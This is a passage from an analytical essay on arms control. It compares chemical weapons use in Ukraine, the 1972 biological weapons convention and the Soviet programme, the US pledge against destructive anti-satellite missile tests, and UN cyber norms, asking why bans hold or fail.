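The evidence on chloropicrin, a more toxic choking agent from the First World War, comes from intelligence services instead of the OPCW's laboratories. In July 2025, Dutch and German agencies said they had identified it and warned that it can kill in enclosed spaces, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch and German Intelligence Say Russia Increasingly Uses Chemical Weapons in Ukraine* (2025). The United States had already imposed sanctions over its alleged use. Reuters could not independently verify at the time that either side had used banned chemicals, according to The Star's *Russian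 use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025).

Devereaux limits his argument to lethal agents, so the use of tear gas in Ukraine does not refute it. But that use does expose a weakness in comparing gas with explosives ton for ton, because tear gas makes explosives more effective by driving soldiers out of cover. Meselson noted in 1990 that American forces in Vietnam had also used CS, a tear gas, alongside conventional weapons. He thought that lethal gas, too, could be much more effective than explosives against unmasked troops in foxholes.

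Drones strengthen this effect. A ton of sarin spread over a square kilometre is only one gram per square metre, and most of it falls on empty ground. A drone can drop a single grenade beside the entrance of an occupied dugout, so the attacker no longer needs tons of gas. Devereaux predicted that chemical warfare would return if some development made it effective again. He was thinking of an agent that could defeat masks and suits, but cheap and accurate delivery may have been enough for tear gas.

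### Does gas return where fronts are static or the victim cannot reply?

An army has a reason to use gas if

v > pR + s

where v is the advantage of gas over the next best weapon, p is the chance of a reply in kind, R is the harm such a reply would do, and s is the cost of being condemned. The value view holds that v is usually small. The reprisal view puts the weight on pR, and the taboo view on s.

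| War | Fronts | Could the victim reply in kind? | Use of chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, Western Front | Mostly static | Yes, within months | Massive, by both sides |
| Second World War in Europe | Mostly mobile, with some long sieges | Yes | None on the battlefield |
| Iraq against Iran | Largely static | Hardly | Extensive, including nerve agents |
| Syria | Long sieges | No | Repeated, mostly against civilians |
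| Russia against Ukraine | Largely static | With tear gas, yes | Widespread tear gas and reported chloropicrin |

Static fronts make gas more attractive, since soldiers in a fixed position are easier to find and the attacker is less worried about contaminating ground it hopes to cross. But a static front is not enough to make an army use gas. The German army besieged Leningrad for more than two years without using it. A victim's inability to retaliate is not enough either. In many wars since 1918 the weaker side had no chemical weapons, and gas was used in only a few of them.

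The value view is wrong to treat the usefulness of gas as fixed. Gas was useful for a short time in 1915, before soldiers had masks, and it has since been useful to armies with drones or with weak alternatives. The view also does not easily explain why governments built an elaborate inspection system for a weapon they did not want, when the zeppelin bomber disappeared without a treaty. Rich countries may have wanted the convention mostly to keep gas from poorer ones, for which it had more value, and that would still be a reason based on military value.

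Fear of retaliation cannot explain the First World War, when both sides could retaliate with gas and both kept using it. It also fits badly with the 1993 convention. If fear of retaliation in kind kept gas off the battlefield, the United States and Russia took a great risk by destroying the weapons they would have retaliated with. They may have trusted nuclear or conventional forces to deter gas, but then the relevant threat was no longer retaliation in kind. Russia's use of tear gas in Ukraine is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because Ukraine could easily obtain tear gas and respond with it.

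The taboo has an uneven record. It did not protect Ethiopians, Iranians or Syrians, and the muted reaction to Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s suggests that governments enforce it less when the victim is unpopular. The Cato Institute traces it partly to British propaganda in 1915, which may have exaggerated gas casualties fivefold to win American sympathy, but a stigma can influence behaviour whatever its origins. Of the three views, only this one easily explains why officials from 34 countries and the European Union jointly protested about tear gas in November 2026, as Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reported. Tear gas grenades have killed few people directly, in a war where lawful weapons have killed vast numbers.

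Stigma may also affect which chemicals armies choose. Syria shifted towards chlorine, and Russia has used mostly riot agents, both of which are easier to deny or excuse than a nerve agent. Supply and usefulness could also explain these choices. Devereaux himself allows that stigma can matter, suggesting that Assad could risk international outrage because he was already isolated, while a government that needed foreign support might have decided differently.

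### Answers to the five questions

Governments changed their view of the shape of gas's military value between the treaties. Between the world wars, chemical warfare specialists argued that gas caused many casualties and did so humanely. By the 1960s, American army studies had found that it added little against protected troops. The army's findings came about thirty years before the 1993 convention, so nobody inferred them from its success.

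Unlike the 1925 protocol, the 1993 convention has many inspectors. They can count and destroy declared stocks, but identifying who used a chemical in battle takes much longer. The OPCW reported on the grenades at Mariivka in less than four months. Ukraine's report on the Illinka attack came out more than two years after the attack, and the OPCW did not blame the Syrian air force for an October 2016 chlorine attack until several years later. Such delays make detection a weak deterrent to an army that wants an immediate advantage.

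Gas carried a stigma before 1914, and the First World War made it stronger. The stigma has not stopped desperate or already isolated governments from using gas, but even they usually deny it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed broad membership because many countries can make mustard gas or obtain chlorine. Nearly all countries have joined, although Egypt and North Korea have not. But the largest reductions depended on the United States and Russia, and US-Soviet negotiations in the 1980s prepared the way for the treaty.

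The largest change was in states' stockpiles. The United States and Russia destroyed tens of thousands of tons of agent, including weapons that the United States was still making in 1990, so the convention probably did more than formalise a decision they had already made. Use changed less. Modern armies had largely stopped using lethal gas on the battlefield before 1993, and Ukraine has now counted more than 14,000 attacks with riot-control agents and other chemicals.

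## Biological weapons: a ban without inspection

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons. His orders, in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), ended every kind of American biological warfare and allowed only defensive research. He renounced only the first use of gas, however, and kept the stockpile to deter other countries and to retaliate.

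### Why the United States gave them up

The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a policy review that April because he expected growing criticism of both programmes. In October, National Security Council staff summarised the results and concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Nobody could reliably predict their effects or confine them to a target. Retaliating with germs would be slow, because the United States would have to notice the attack, deliver its own germs and wait for the enemy to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would probably be redundant.

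The full report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), and the staff summary help to explain why Nixon kept gas but not germs:

| | Gas | Germs |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Usually short | Delayed by incubation |
| Amount needed | Large | A little could infect hundreds of square miles |
| Protecting soldiers | Harder, because they need special clothing as well as masks | Easier |
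| American stocks in 1969 | About 30,000 tons | Small, with eight aircraft sprayers |
| Yearly budget | $172 million, including tear gas, herbicides and defence | $36 million |
| Nixon's decision | Keep for deterrence and retaliation | Renounce |

The officials' description implies that the military value of biological weapons levels off early, though they did not discuss marginal value directly. If a small amount of an agent can infect a whole region, more of it adds little, and a disease that spreads too far can harm the side that released it.

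The armed services had shown little interest in germ weapons. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalls that the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick struggled to find buyers. A commander needs to know how many aircraft to send, which depends on the dose that makes people ill. Researchers established that dose for tularemia, or rabbit fever, by infecting hundreds of volunteers and then treating them, but as far as Meselson knows the air force still did not want the weapon. He also doubts that the military ever approved a germ weapon as standard equipment, but he seems to misremember, because the 1969 report mentions a standard germ warhead for the Sergeant missile, though the military never produced it in quantity.

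Some officers disagreed. A retired general who had run the American programme claimed in 1964 that spraying the Soviet Union with brucellosis, which causes fever, could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were the only body that might have wanted to keep a full capability.

Meselson had a different objection, which would have applied even if the weapons worked. When he visited Fort Detrick in 1963, a colonel told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop, because the United States benefited from strategic weapons that almost nobody else could afford. St Vincent had objected to Fulton's submarine for a similar reason.

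This argument carries less weight in the declassified papers. The council's staff thought that virtually any industrial nation could make germ weapons, but knew of none that considered them important to its security. The fear of cheap weapons better explains why the United States wanted a treaty. According to the report, if the country was giving up its own germ weapons, it would gain by persuading others to do the same.

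Politics also mattered. The staff called the political consequences of keeping a full capability "unacceptable", and Nixon wanted credit as a peacemaker. In February 1970 he also gave up toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Meselson says Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told him that only the section on the president's credibility in his paper on toxins had mattered to Nixon. But giving up toxins meant little militarily, since the Joint Chiefs thought only one of those in the American programme was worth developing.

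### The convention of 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. It also bans equipment for using them as weapons. The convention has no list of forbidden germs, so legality depends on purpose, which is much harder to observe than the germs themselves. A laboratory may, for example, grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

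The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The 1969 report had warned American officials that the United States could not detect violations by its own means, and that accepting an unverifiable treaty would make it harder to insist on inspections elsewhere. But it pointed out that the treaty would leave the United States no less safe if the country was going to limit itself to research anyway.

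The convention was shallow for the United States by Downs and colleagues' standard, because the country had already decided to do most of what the treaty required. But the CIA defied Nixon's order and kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. A Senate committee exposed this in 1975, the year the convention took effect.

### The Soviet programme

Meselson argued in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* that the American example could have an important and possibly decisive effect on other countries. That example did not restrain the Soviet Union. Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* that the Soviet government became one of the convention's three official custodians and then secretly expanded its research.

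According to Cross and Carus in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?* (2025), the Soviet programme lasted more than sixty years and employed tens of thousands of people. Most countries' programmes had fewer than a hundred staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are thought to have learned how to spread germs on a large scale.

Other governments learned of the Soviet programme slowly. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted its existence in 1992. A former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the failure to assess the programme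 correctly the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

The purpose of the Soviet programme is still unclear. Cross and Carus find so little evidence of a plan for using germs in battle that they wonder whether the Soviet military ever had one. Ken Alibek, a scientist who worked in the programme, distinguished nuclear weapons, which cause mass destruction, from germs, which cause mass casualties. On that view, germs could do something nuclear weapons could not, whereas the American review had treated them as a slower way of doing the same job.

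Soviet officials may also have believed that they were keeping up with the United States. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) notes that the CIA's hidden stock and the general's boast about brucellosis strengthened Soviet suspicions that the American programme had never stopped. Nixon's order made those suspicions harder to disprove, because it allowed research into offensive uses where defence required it.

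### One technology, two curves

Both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals and access to much the same biology, yet the United States gave up germ weapons while the Soviet Union expanded its programme. The value view can explain this if Soviet leaders saw more military value in germ weapons than American leaders did. But there is hardly any independent evidence of what they thought the weapons were worth, and inferring a high value from the size of the Soviet programme would be circular.

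A simpler explanation, on the checking view, is that the Soviet Union cheated because it expected to get away with it. In the contest model used earlier, a country caught cheating after one round lost future savings worth 23.3. If a round lasts a year and the country expects to stay hidden for fifteen years, the loss shrinks to about 0.16. A weapon that cost nothing to make would then be worth building in secret even if it raised the country's chance of winning by only 0.05 percentage points.

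Weak checking cannot fully explain the Soviet programme, though, because it cost a great deal and somebody had to want the weapons. Cross and Carus think that large military programmes owed much to internal politics and bureaucracy, as well as to perceived threats. Scientific advisers often promoted germ weapons with only a vague idea of their military use, and the people running some programmes looked for a purpose after starting them. The Soviet programme was already decades old in 1972, and its managers would have lost budgets and careers by closing it, whatever the weapons were worth to the country.

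This is a problem for the value view, because a state's military advantage may matter less than the interests of the people who run its programmes. Those interests were weaker in the United States, where the programme was small, the armed services did not want its weapons, and critics could attack it in Congress and the press.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

During the 1990s, after Yeltsin's admission, governments negotiated a protocol to add monitoring to the convention. The Bush administration rejected it in July 2001, doubting that it could verify compliance and fearing that it would expose American biodefence work and companies' confidential information.

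The doubts about verification were well founded. Daley points out that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Large weapons programmes also tended to keep factories ready for wartime instead of stockpiling weapons in bulk, so an inspector might find a working vaccine plant and no weapons.

Biodefence created the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Scientists who study possible attacks know which ones their country cannot stop, so inspectors checking that a laboratory's work was defensive could also learn about those weaknesses.

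The commercial objection may have been weaker than it looked. Meselson blames the American drug industry's trade association, which he says assumed, without asking its members, that factory visits would harm them. Roy Vagelos, the head of Merck, later told him over lunch that the company would have welcomed verification. Merck made its money from patented drugs, so it had few secrets in its factories. But Vagelos would not have let inspectors into Merck's research laboratories, and research is the stage at which weapons work is hardest to tell from civilian science. One executive's opinion is also not enough to establish what the whole industry wanted.

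Governments also disagreed about export controls. The Bush administration was sceptical of treaties in general. In the same year, it rejected the Kyoto climate agreement and announced that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences. A government keener on the protocol might have accepted the same technical risks.

Meselson would like a verification protocol, but only a good one, because a system that critics could easily dismiss might convince governments that cheating is safe. He thinks a treaty is useful even without inspections, and credits a Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate the chemical convention with the reason. The diplomat said that when a committee discusses starting a weapons programme, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. The best counterexample is the Soviet Union, which pursued a biological weapons programme despite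 the treaty.

### Talks and accusations since 2022

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it, including on compliance and verification. The group was still meeting in Geneva on 7 December 2026, when UN secretary-general António Guterres warned in a video address that AI could greatly increase the threat of biological weapons (*AI boosting biological weapons threat*, Hürriyet Daily News). Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures should also cover threats to agriculture and equipment. This would close gaps but also bring more civilian work under scrutiny.

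President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. Software might help spot suspicious patterns in trade records, publications or satellite images. It would probably work best against large military programmes, which can leave traces such as special units and training exercises. A small programme inside an ordinary laboratory may leave almost none. Writing about the monitoring of AI training, Daley warns that better analysis reveals more secrets from the same data, which could make governments less willing to share it.

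In April 2025 the US government said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes and that Iran still intended to research germ weapons. It also had concerns about some Chinese activities. Russia has for years accused the United States of running germ weapons programmes. Cross and Carus call these accusations disinformation, but without inspectors neither side has an agreed way to prove its case.

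### Could new biology change the curve?

The 1969 review rejected germ weapons partly because they were unreliable and hard to control. Advances in biology, including AI-assisted design, might weaken those objections. If a state could predict an agent's effects, or limit them to a chosen target, it would have less reason to fear harming itself. That would make the weapon more valuable and endanger a ban that depends on its low value.

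Other objections would be harder to remove. Illness would still take time to develop, and a nuclear-armed state would still have another way to threaten an enemy's population. Defenders can also use new biology to detect and treat disease.

Cross and Carus doubt that scientific progress will start an arms race. The life sciences have advanced enormously without a matching rise in the number of state programmes, and the COVID-19 pandemic showed how unpredictably a contagious disease can spread. They also cite Cambridge researchers who argue that designers would still need repeated physical tests, however much AI helped them. AI has improved a great deal since their article appeared in October 2025, so their judgement of its effects is less secure than their argument about motives. They still see a use for germs and toxins in assassination and sabotage, where a government mainly wants to avoid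 blame. Small amounts may be enough for those purposes, and the weapons' lack of battlefield value offers no protection against such use.

### The five questions for germ weapons

American officials recorded their low opinion of germ weapons before the convention existed, so they did not form it in hindsight. No comparable Soviet assessment has come to light, so we don't know the shape of the weapons' military value for the Soviet Union, which broke the ban most seriously.

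Nobody could check compliance with the ban, and an accident and a defector revealed more about the Soviet programme than routine intelligence did. The ban on blinding lasers also lacked inspectors, but no state is known to have built a large secret programme around them. A ban on weapons of low military value can therefore succeed or fail when checks are weak.

The stigma is strong enough that nearly every government with a programme has hidden it. Cross and Carus nevertheless think low usefulness explains the small number of programmes better than a taboo does, because the norms have arguably weakened in recent years without more states starting programmes.

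The ban needed wide membership because many countries could make germ weapons. But its largest failure came from the Soviet Union, which could have settled much of the matter with the United States alone.

The convention's effect on behaviour is hard to see. The United States gave up its biological weapons before the convention, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing it. Cross and Carus count ten active offensive programmes at the peak in the late 1970s, just after the ban took effect. The number has since dropped to a historic low, but some programmes ended because governments fell, as in Rhodesia and South Africa. Biological warfare was already rare before 1972. The only large-scale use Cross and Carus identify was by Japan against China during the Second World War.

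## Anti-satellite missile tests: giving up the test and keeping the weapon

Radars soon detect the wreckage of a destroyed satellite, so a government cannot hide it the way it can hide a germ laboratory for decades. In April 2022 the United States pledged to stop destroying satellites in tests of "direct-ascent" missiles, which fly up from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and hit a satellite without first going into orbit. The pledge still allows the country to build and keep such missiles, and to fire them in a war.

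### How a missile destroys a satellite

A booster lifts a small "kill vehicle" to the satellite's altitude and releases it. Sensors guide the kill vehicle into the satellite, and they collide so fast that it needs no explosive. In the 1960s designers considered nuclear warheads (Samson, 2022, *Victoria Samson speaks to the UN on earth-to-space threats*), but later programmes relied on direct hits.

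Missile defence uses much the same equipment as anti-satellite weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains that a missile can usually lift its payload straight up to about half its maximum range. An interceptor with a range of 2,000 kilometres could therefore reach satellites about 1,000 kilometres up, but not early-warning satellites at about 36,000 kilometres. A satellite is also an easier target than a warhead, because it follows a predictable path and has no decoys.

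In 2008 the United States shot down one of its own failed spy satellites before it fell to Earth. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), a team adapted three ship-launched missile-defence interceptors for the job within three months and needed only a single intercept. The institute says the mission was not meant to demonstrate an anti-satellite weapon. It still showed that a country with good missile defences can have an anti-satellite weapon at short notice.

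Four countries have destroyed satellites with missiles, and the amount of debris has varied enormously:

| Test | Approximate altitude | Trackable pieces |
|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | More than 3,500 |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | About 175 |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | About 130 |
| Russia, November 2021 | 485 km | More than 1,800 |

Altitude also affects how long the danger lasts. Traces of air soon drag low debris down, but pieces at 865 kilometres can stay up for decades. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a briefing that urges Washington to keep the pledge, reports that more than 2,500 pieces from China's 2007 test were still in orbit 18 years later. The foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all four countries' tests, of which 2,773 are still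 in orbit. Most of those probably came from the Chinese test.

Debris endangers the tester's satellites along with everyone else's. A collision can throw fragments hundreds of kilometres higher, or even more than a thousand. After the Russian test, the crew of the International Space Station, which included Russian cosmonauts, sheltered in their capsules for two hours. The station had to dodge debris from the same test the following June. *On the Increased Risk of Kessler Syndrome by Anti-Satellite Tests* (Liang, Fanto and Signoracci, 2023) finds that such tests can greatly raise the chance of runaway growth in debris, in which fragments hit satellites and create more fragments.

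### The American pledge and the UN vote

The Russian test largely prompted the American pledge, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced five months later. Canada, New Zealand and Japan followed within months, and by January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same promise.

In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed a US-led resolution, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, which called on all states to commit not to conduct such tests. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, according to SpaceNews (2023). China and Russia voted against it and India abstained, so of the four countries that have conducted such tests, only the United States has accepted the limit. The resolution is not legally binding. Most of the governments that voted for it have never made the pledge themselves, although a country without such missiles would give up nothing by doing so.

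Opponents said the limit was too narrow because it did not cover developing, deploying or using the missiles, or weapons based in space. The American pledge also mentioned the Chinese and Russian tests but not the earlier American one. The United States benefited considerably in diplomacy. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how American diplomats had often been on the defensive in UN votes on space until Washington and its allies began talking about responsible behaviour instead of which objects count as weapons.

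The pledge still appears to stand under the Trump administration, which says little about it. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, published in October 2026, treats it as a current promise that any administration can drop because Congress never made it law. The United States' *Thematic Discussion on Outer Space* (2025), a statement to a UN committee, favoured non-binding measures and did not mention the pledge. In July 2026 American diplomats put seven proposals for responsible behaviour to a UN working group, and the pledge was not among them.

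On 1 December 2026 President Trump told reporters, "We test weapons in space." This does not necessarily contradict the pledge, which bans only tests that destroy a satellite with a direct-ascent missile.

### Four arguments that destructive tests achieve little

In August 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, published its case that destructive tests have little military or strategic benefit. Its title says they "score low", but the essay has no scoring system, numerical scores or ranking of tests. Its method is argument from technical facts and past cases, and its criteria are effectively the four things a government might hope to get from a test:

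1. **Military advantage.** Debris is lasting and indiscriminate, so it can damage satellites that the tester's own forces depend on, and it can alienate allies.
2. **Coercion.** Everyone knows who carried out the test, and it threatens many countries at once, so it is a poor way to put pressure on one adversary.
3. **Showing a new capability.** Adversaries already know about a state's interceptors from public research, parades and their use in war.
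4. **Proving that the weapon works.** Intercepting a missile is harder than hitting a satellite, so missile-defence tests and simulations can do this without debris.

The argument that a test harms the tester's own satellites is much stronger for the Chinese test than for the Indian one, whose debris came down fairly quickly. Its strength also depends on how many satellites the tester has. *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (Salter, 2026) treats orbits as a shared resource that no single owner has enough reason to protect. A country that owns one in twenty of the satellites at risk bears roughly a twentieth of the expected damage and imposes the rest on others. Salter once thought that harm to a country's reputation would make deliberate destruction rare enough to ignore, but Russia carried out its test five years later.

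India's test counts against the claim that a country can show it has the capability without testing it. Indian officials had said for years that India could destroy a satellite but had not tried, and in 2019 the government decided to prove it. LiveLaw's *Allow Me To Disrupt Your Orbit* attributes such tests partly to prestige and the wish to deter adversaries. A government may value a demonstration even if foreign experts would have believed in the capability without one. The claim is more convincing for a country that has already destroyed a satellite.

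The Federation of American Scientists cites the American pledge as evidence that tests aren't needed to prove the weapon works, since the United States would hardly have made the pledge without confidence in its weapons. This reasoning is close to circular. The 2008 intercept is better evidence because it succeeded on the first attempt, with borrowed equipment, 14 years before the pledge.

### What one more test is worth

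A simple formula shows why later tests teach less. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after s successes in n trials, someone who began with no idea of the odds should put the chance of another success at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If every test so far has worked, the estimates are:

| Successful tests so far | Estimated chance that the next one works | Percentage points added by one more success |
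|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16.7 |
| 1 | 67% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 83% | 2.4 |
| 19 | 95% | 0.2 |

A twentieth test at a given altitude would produce about as much debris as the first, while the benefit of each test shrinks. The net value of testing therefore falls and eventually turns negative. Missile-defence tests make this happen sooner, because they give a state many of its successful intercepts before it has hit a satellite.

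The formula wrongly treats all tests as equally informative. A planner might object that a weapon never tested against a real satellite is hard to trust, and that tests are meant to find faults. One failure after 19 successes would cut the estimate to 91 percent, a much bigger change than another success would bring. But engineers can find most faults by aiming to miss narrowly, or by hitting a target that is not in orbit, so that the wreckage falls back to Earth.

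Armed forces also have substitutes for the missile. Secure World Foundation reports that 13 countries have or are developing ways to attack satellites, but that armed forces in current wars have used only non-destructive ones. Jamming can block a satellite's signals for only as long as an army needs, and it is harder to trace than a missile launch. As with dazzling lasers, having a lawful alternative makes it easier for states to accept the limit.

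Anti-satellite missiles may have become less valuable against some targets. One missile usually destroys one satellite, which is a serious loss for an enemy that relies on a handful of large spy satellites but a minor one for an enemy with thousands of small ones. Secure World Foundation makes this point about the spread of large satellite networks.

But a country that gains little from one more test may still value the weapon highly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) argues that Russia sees destroying American satellites as part of its plan for nuclear war, and invests in anti-satellite weapons to keep its nuclear deterrent credible. A country that depends less on satellites than its enemy also has less to fear from debris. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) argues that the United States' "overwhelming reliance" on space gives it a strong interest in leading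 a ban. The value curve for the same missile can therefore have a different shape for each country.

### Space weapons in late 2026

On 14 September 2026 the secretary of the US Air Force, Troy Meink, said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons". It was the first time the country had acknowledged having weapons in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). Meink did not say whether they physically strike other satellites or interfere with them in some other way. The next day the head of the Space Force suggested that they could both protect American satellites and act against satellites supporting an enemy's attack. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nuclear weapons in orbit but not these weapons.

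On 1 December the Pentagon confirmed that China had recently tested a space weapon. Reuters reported that the test took place in October and left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft (cited in Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*). Reuters later reported that a Chinese satellite had tried to shoot down a missile launched from Earth. On 5 December Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, confirmed that China had used a weapon from space (Altman, 2026, *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander*). Paparo said China had also launched a missile from the ground to obscure the test, so it is unclear whether that missile was really the target.

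Russia meanwhile made its satellites harder to identify. A convention of the 1970s requires states to register what they launch, including the orbit and general purpose of each object. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *俄羅斯終止向聯合國通報軍用衛星 撕毀半世紀太空公約* that Russia told the UN in late August that it would stop reporting its military satellites, citing a Russian law of July 2025. It had already failed to report Kosmos-2600, which it launched in February. Other countries can still track the satellites by radar and telescope, as the astronomer Jonathan McDowell points out, but Russia will no longer tell them the satellites' names or purposes.

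Golden Dome, the American missile defence plan that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would put many more weapons in orbit, including satellites that would ram enemy missiles while their engines were still burning. *Space security governance* (Raju 2026) gives Trump's cost figure of $175 billion and independent estimates from $161 billion to $542 billion. Many experts doubt that such interceptors would reliably stop a missile attack. But the interceptors could probably hit satellites, so China and Russia regard them as a threat to both their nuclear forces and their spacecraft.

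None of these developments breaks the American pledge, which covers direct-ascent missiles but not interceptors that start from orbit, even if they create just as much debris. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes banning all tests that create debris, including tests of weapons in orbit.

A nuclear-armed satellite would be even more destructive. In November 2026, Western intelligence agencies reportedly assessed that Russia could launch one within weeks, according to the Lowy Institute's *Moscow's scorched-orbit option*. German officials took the reports seriously but do not appear to have confirmed them. One study suggests that a nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable nearly 98 percent of the satellites there within a week. Such a weapon would be attractive for attacking networks of thousands of satellites, against which single missiles have become less useful. It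 would also violate the Outer Space Treaty.

### Agreement or lack of need?

No country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile in the five years since November 2021. This is only weak evidence of success, because such tests were already rare. The four tests in the table took place over almost 15 years, or about one every 3.7 years. If tests happened at random at that rate, there would be about a 26 percent chance of none in five years. Eleven years also passed between the American and Indian tests, when no country had made any pledge.

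China rejected the limit but has not destroyed a satellite since 2007. It has continued to test interceptors, and its October 2026 test reportedly avoided dangerous debris. The condemnation in 2007 may have had some effect, but China also has many more satellites to protect now, and it may have already learned what it wanted to know.

American history provides a better test of whether a limit makes a government give up something it wants. In 1985 Congress barred the Pentagon from testing against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. The following year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban, which suggests that the government wanted to continue testing. By contrast, the Pentagon strongly supported the 2022 pledge. Two members of Congress introduced resolutions that December backing the UN vote, and both lapsed without a dispute. By Downs and colleagues'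 standard, the 1985 law was much deeper than the 2022 pledge.

A pledge that changes little today might still matter later. Some of the countries that joined could probably conduct a test. Japan, for instance, has interceptors of the type the United States used in 2008. The pledge would also make it more embarrassing for a future American president to order a test. Preventing even one high-altitude test would help a good deal, because so much of the remaining debris probably comes from China's.

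But the pledge has not controlled the weapons. Meink said in December that the United States and its allies had long held back from developing space weapons in the hope that others would do the same, but that after decades of Chinese tests, holding back had become "irresponsible". He is an official defending his own programme, and secret American work may have begun well before he thinks restraint became irresponsible. If his account is roughly right, though, the United States stopped holding back on weapons it valued while keeping its promise not to carry out tests it did not need.

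The Lowy Institute's article similarly concludes that each side offers to limit what it can most easily do without. China and Russia want a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, which would stop Golden Dome. The United States prefers rules of behaviour, starting with a pledge that restrains the kind of test China and Russia have carried out.

### The five questions for the test pledge

In July 2021, before the pledge and four months before the Russian test, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, instructed the armed forces in writing to limit long-lived debris in their space operations. The instruction is good evidence that American officials saw little value in destructive tests, though it doesn't show that they saw little value in the missiles. No comparable public record exists of what Chinese or Russian officials thought.

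Compliance with this limit is unusually easy to check, because radars can detect the debris and the launch site identifies the tester. It is much harder to tell whether a missile-defence interceptor is also meant for satellites, or what a satellite is for when it approaches another. The pledge limits tests, which are easy to see and have little military value. The value view and the checking view therefore both predict that it will hold, so it is little help in choosing between them.

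Anti-satellite tests carry some stigma, but more because of the debris than because of the weapon. After its 2021 test, Russia insisted that the fragments were harmless but did not apologise for being able to destroy satellites. Governments now speak openly about weapons in orbit that they would once have kept quiet about.

Very few states had to agree, because only four had ever carried out an anti-satellite missile test. Three of those four did not agree to stop. The large majority at the UN may strengthen the norm, but most of those countries had no tests to give up.

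The United States had gone 14 years without destroying a satellite when it pledged not to do so again, and it has kept the pledge. Nobody can yet identify a test that the pledge prevented.

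## Cyber norms: is the obstacle rising value or hidden conduct?

A break-in to a computer network may stay hidden for years, unlike an anti-satellite test, but governments have still tried to set limits in cyberspace. In July 2015 experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed at the UN on eleven voluntary norms. Under most of them, states should do something helpful, such as report software flaws, protect their own infrastructure or assist a country under attack. Under a few, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, attack another country's computer emergency teams or damage its critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The General Assembly endorsed the norms that December, and all UN members reaffirmed them in 2021.

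The norm on critical infrastructure covers operations that violate international law and intentionally damage infrastructure or disrupt its service to the public. This narrow wording does not clearly cover a government that breaks into a power company's network but has not yet caused damage or disruption.

A UN working group then discussed the subject for four years. On 11 July 2025, its members adopted by consensus a final report that created the first permanent UN forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism (Meyer 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). The forum spent much of 2026 organising itself. In March it elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair, but Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that the session ended without an agreed agenda because Iran and Russia wanted changes.

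Members of the UN Global Mechanism adopted its agenda in July and made 324 statements in five days. They also argued over which outside organisations could attend, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. A Russian account, NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), explains that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements. The transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) shows that on the last day Russia accused NATO members of supporting attacks on its networks, and Ukraine defended publicly naming those responsible for malicious operations. López scheduled the first meetings of two smaller groups, on threats to infrastructure and on helping countries protect it, for 7 to 11 December. The forum decides by consensus, and Global Partners Digital (2026)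 warned in April that this could paralyse it.

### What one more break-in is worth

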